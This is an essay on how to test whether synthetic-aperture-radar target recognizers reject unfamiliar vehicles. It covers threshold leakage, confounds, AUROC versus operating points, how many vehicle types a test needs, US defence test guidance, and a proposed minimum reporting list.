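The easiest mistake is to choose the threshold using the test's own unknowns. Flynn and colleagues trained groups of 25 networks on synthetic SAR images plus up to 250 measured ones. Training pushes confusers toward feature vectors of length zero and mission targets toward a length of at least 50. The recognizer labels an image "unknown" when the average length across the networks is below a threshold. The team chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the shares of confusers and mission targets flagged as unknown, and they don't describe using separate confusers to choose it.

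In an invented example, a detector flags an image as unknown if its score is above a cut-off. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for known targets, 3 for an unlisted truck and 1 for a lookalike tank. A cut-off of 1.5 best separates the truck from known targets, flagging 93% of truck images and 7% of known targets, but it flags only 31% of the lookalike's images. A team that tuned the cut-off on the lookalike instead would lower it to 0.5 and report catching 69% of the lookalike's images, but it would also flag 31% of known targets.

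Testers can avoid this by using one set of unknowns for tuning and another for the final score. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* already divides MSTAR suitably during training. Each training task treats four of the six known types as known and the other two as unknown, and four further types remain for the test. An engineer could set a threshold using all 15 possible pairs of temporary unknowns, then keep it fixed for the test.

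Unknowns from a different collection can also be easy to reject because of something other than the vehicle, such as the ground. A background-only control can reveal this. Flynn and colleagues built their dataset by adding MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. If the ten mission targets are SAMPLE's own ten vehicles, the confusers all come from the added images, and a difference in processing between the two sets could help the network reject them. Both sets include the T-72, so testers could check for this by scoring T-72 images from the added set. If the recognizer flagged those as often as the confusers, it would be reacting to the source of the images.

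A third problem is that the pretraining data may have included the "unknown" type, as it probably did for some networks tested on ImageNet-OOD. Holding a class out of the final training stage doesn't remove what the network learned earlier. Testers can search pretraining labels and captions for the vehicle's name, but they won't find unlabeled pictures that way. They can also compare the network with one trained from scratch on the same known vehicles, though that network will also lack the useful general features that pretraining supplies. Testing on new images of a vehicle that first appeared after the pretraining data was gathered would give better evidence.

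AUROC reported without an operating point can hide poor performance at the threshold a user would choose. The table shows Flynn and colleagues' results with 250 measured training images.

| System | AUROC | Accuracy on mission targets alone | Accuracy with confusers and the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25 networks, outputs averaged | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
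| 25 networks, outputs combined by another network | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

Despite a high AUROC of 0.952, the system was wrong about one image in four, even with a cut-off chosen to suit the test. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the loss to confusers that the system misclassified as two particular mission targets. Combining its outputs with another network's left AUROC almost unchanged but raised overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Their test set, as they define it, also contains leftover images of in-library confusers, so the AUROC may include types that the networks had learned to reject.

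*A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (Zelnio, Ross and Bryant, 2005) also gives operating points. Modeling confusers explicitly raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94. When the system detected 90% of targets, using confuser and likelihood models together reduced the share of unfamiliar vehicles (out-of-library confusers) mistaken for targets from 50% to 35%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, that 35% false-alarm rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88, so the 0.94 may come from a test that included easier confusers.

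### Why testers should count vehicle types

Suppose a test has 1,000 images of each of three unknown vehicles, and two detectors each accept 20% of all the images as known. The first accepts 20% of each vehicle's images, while the second accepts 2% of the images of two vehicles and 56% of the images of the third. A force using the second detector would usually misidentify the third vehicle, but the overall rate doesn't show this. Images of one type of vehicle share its shape, so a detector tends to accept or reject them together, and even 1,000 of them show little about how it would handle another type.

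Testers can instead decide in advance what counts as failing on a type, such as accepting more than 20% of its images as known. If the true share of types that the detector fails on is *f*, the chance that it passes on all of *n* independently drawn types is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound after a test with no failures:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

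| Types tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the share of types failed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

A perfect score on two confusers, the number in the three-class MSTAR benchmark, would therefore be compatible with failure on three-quarters of all unfamiliar types. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* uses six known and four unknown vehicles, and a recognizer that passed on all four unknowns could still fail on about half of all unfamiliar types. In a test of ten types, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% with no failures and 39% with one. A test that allows one failure needs 93 types to show a rate under 5%.

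When the goal is to estimate the average share of images accepted, survey statisticians use a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When outcomes for images of the same type are correlated, the effective number of independent images is N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where N is the total number of images, m is the number per type, and ρ is the correlation. With 3,000 images split evenly among three types and a ρ of 0.3, this is 3,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 10. If the detector accepts 10% of the images, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 0.55 if every image were treated as independent.

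Ten times as many images of the same three vehicle types would leave the effective sample size at about 10. Spreading the original 3,000 images over 30 types would raise it to about 98. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same type, and three types are too few to estimate that correlation well.

Publication adds another bias. If 20 detectors each fail on 20% of types and are tested on ten types with independent results, each has an 11% chance of a perfect score, and there is a 90% chance that at least one gets it. Real detectors tend to fail on the same vehicles, which makes the effect smaller. But researchers have been comparing methods on MSTAR's ten vehicles for decades, so the best published result is likely to be partly luck.

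These calculations all assume that the unknown targets in the test and those met later are random draws from the same population. MSTAR's vehicles were not chosen at random from the world's armored vehicles. An opponent also chooses what to field and may learn which vehicles or disguises get past the detector. A detector that fails on only 5% of types would fail in most encounters if the opponent mainly used one of those types.

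### Official guidance on unfamiliar inputs

US military testing has two main stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building a system, and operational testing examines how well it works for its users under realistic conditions. The main document for developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

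The guidebook treats unfamiliar inputs mainly under "runtime assurance", in which a monitor tracks the machine-learning model and switches to a more dependable alternative when the model appears unreliable. The monitor might check whether an input lies outside the range of the data used to develop the model, which is OOD detection. Testers have to verify that the monitor can detect in real time whether the model is dependable, that switching works, and that the alternative performs adequately. If the alternative is a person, they also check for problems such as fatigue, slow response and bias.

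The guidebook also recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A neural network's performance may not change smoothly between the conditions tested, although ordinary test plans assume that it does. The guidebook therefore advises testers to search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next. Applied to unknown vehicles, such a search could find a type and viewing angle that the recognizer consistently accepts. Its results couldn't be used in the 59-type calculation because the search doesn't sample at random.

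The guidebook warns that the "knee" of the ROC curve may not be the right threshold for the mission, even though it seems to offer the best trade-off. Flynn and colleagues' cut-off is this kind of point, giving equal weight to a missed confuser and a rejected target, though a commander might consider one error far worse. According to the guidebook, the testing community is also expected to insist on authority over data reserved for independent tests. The same arrangement would suit images of unknown vehicles, since developers can't tune a threshold on images they have never had.

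The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which followed in September 2025, lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" as a consequence of black-box components. Its methods include automated searches for outliers, runtime assurance and certification by task. Before either guidebook, the National Academies noted in a 2023 study on AI in the Air Force that testers can also test monitors that look for performance outside a system's specifications.

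The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024 but may soon be revised or replaced. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March by the Pentagon's operational test director, announces plans to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The office was still operating then, under an official performing the director's duties. Official web pages can be out of date. An undated page from DTE&A, the developmental test office, lists the autonomous-systems guidebook as still in development, although the Pentagon has released it. Anyone planning a test in late 2026 should check whether the manual has been replaced before relying on it.

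### What a pass allows a user to claim

Developers would like to claim that a detector that passes can reject unfamiliar targets in general. Testers could partly support this claim by drawing target types at random from a large catalog, as pollsters sample voters. ATRNet-STAR, an existing radar dataset, has 40 civilian types, enough for four rounds with ten different types held out each time. If no type failed, the upper bound on the failure rate across types would be about 7%, provided that the results were independent and the four separately trained recognizers were equivalent. A comparable military catalog would still omit hidden vehicles, which the general claim most needs to cover. The AI guidebook's executive summary also lists several features of AI systems that undermine testers' ability to generalize from particular tests.

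A narrower claim covers only a list of threats, such as "this recognizer rejects the T-62 and the T-90". Testers examine every type on the list, so they don't have to assume that one type represents another. They still have to sample individual vehicles, places, angles and weather, because hundreds of images of one T-62 in one field are weak evidence about other T-62s elsewhere. This claim fits the guidebooks' emphasis on intended missions and tasks, and Fang and colleagues' finding that detection is easier to learn for a restricted set of situations. A vehicle on the list is arguably no longer unknown, and engineers with enough images can often train the recognizer to name it. But a user may have too few images for training and still want a test.

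Other researchers use a test only to compare detectors, which takes far fewer types because both detectors are tested on the same vehicles. If two detectors were equally good, a given one would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of doing better on all of five independent types. Five types can therefore support the claim that one detector is usually better, while showing that it rarely fails takes 59 types without a failure. But Tajwar and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the data, so a detector that does better on five trucks may still do worse on tanks.

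Most published radar tests support at most a comparison on the vehicles used. A military test with several examples of each listed threat, imaged in several places, could support the narrower claim about those threats. The general claim would need dozens of independently chosen types, and even then would cover only vehicles like those in the catalog.

### A minimum report

The following list is the author's own proposal and doesn't come from official guidance. A report on a test with unknown targets should give at least:

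1. The known and unknown types by name, with the grade of each unknown and the reason for choosing it.
2. The data used to set the threshold and every other setting, with confirmation that the final unknowns played no part.
3. The number of physical vehicles, locations and images for each unknown type.
4. The share of each unknown type accepted as known at the fixed threshold, and the known name it most often received.
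5. The share of known targets flagged as unknown at the same threshold, separately for each type and condition.
6. The number of types failed, the definition of failure, and the upper bound if the types were independent draws.
7. The pretraining data, and the result of a search for the unknown types in it.
8. The results of a background-only control and of known vehicles from the same collection as the unknowns.
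9. Unknown recall for the whole system, if it has to find targets as well as classify them.

Most of this requires little extra computing. A table comparing true types with the recognizer's answers at one fixed threshold supplies items 4 and 5 and most of item 6. The main expense is collecting data on more vehicle types.
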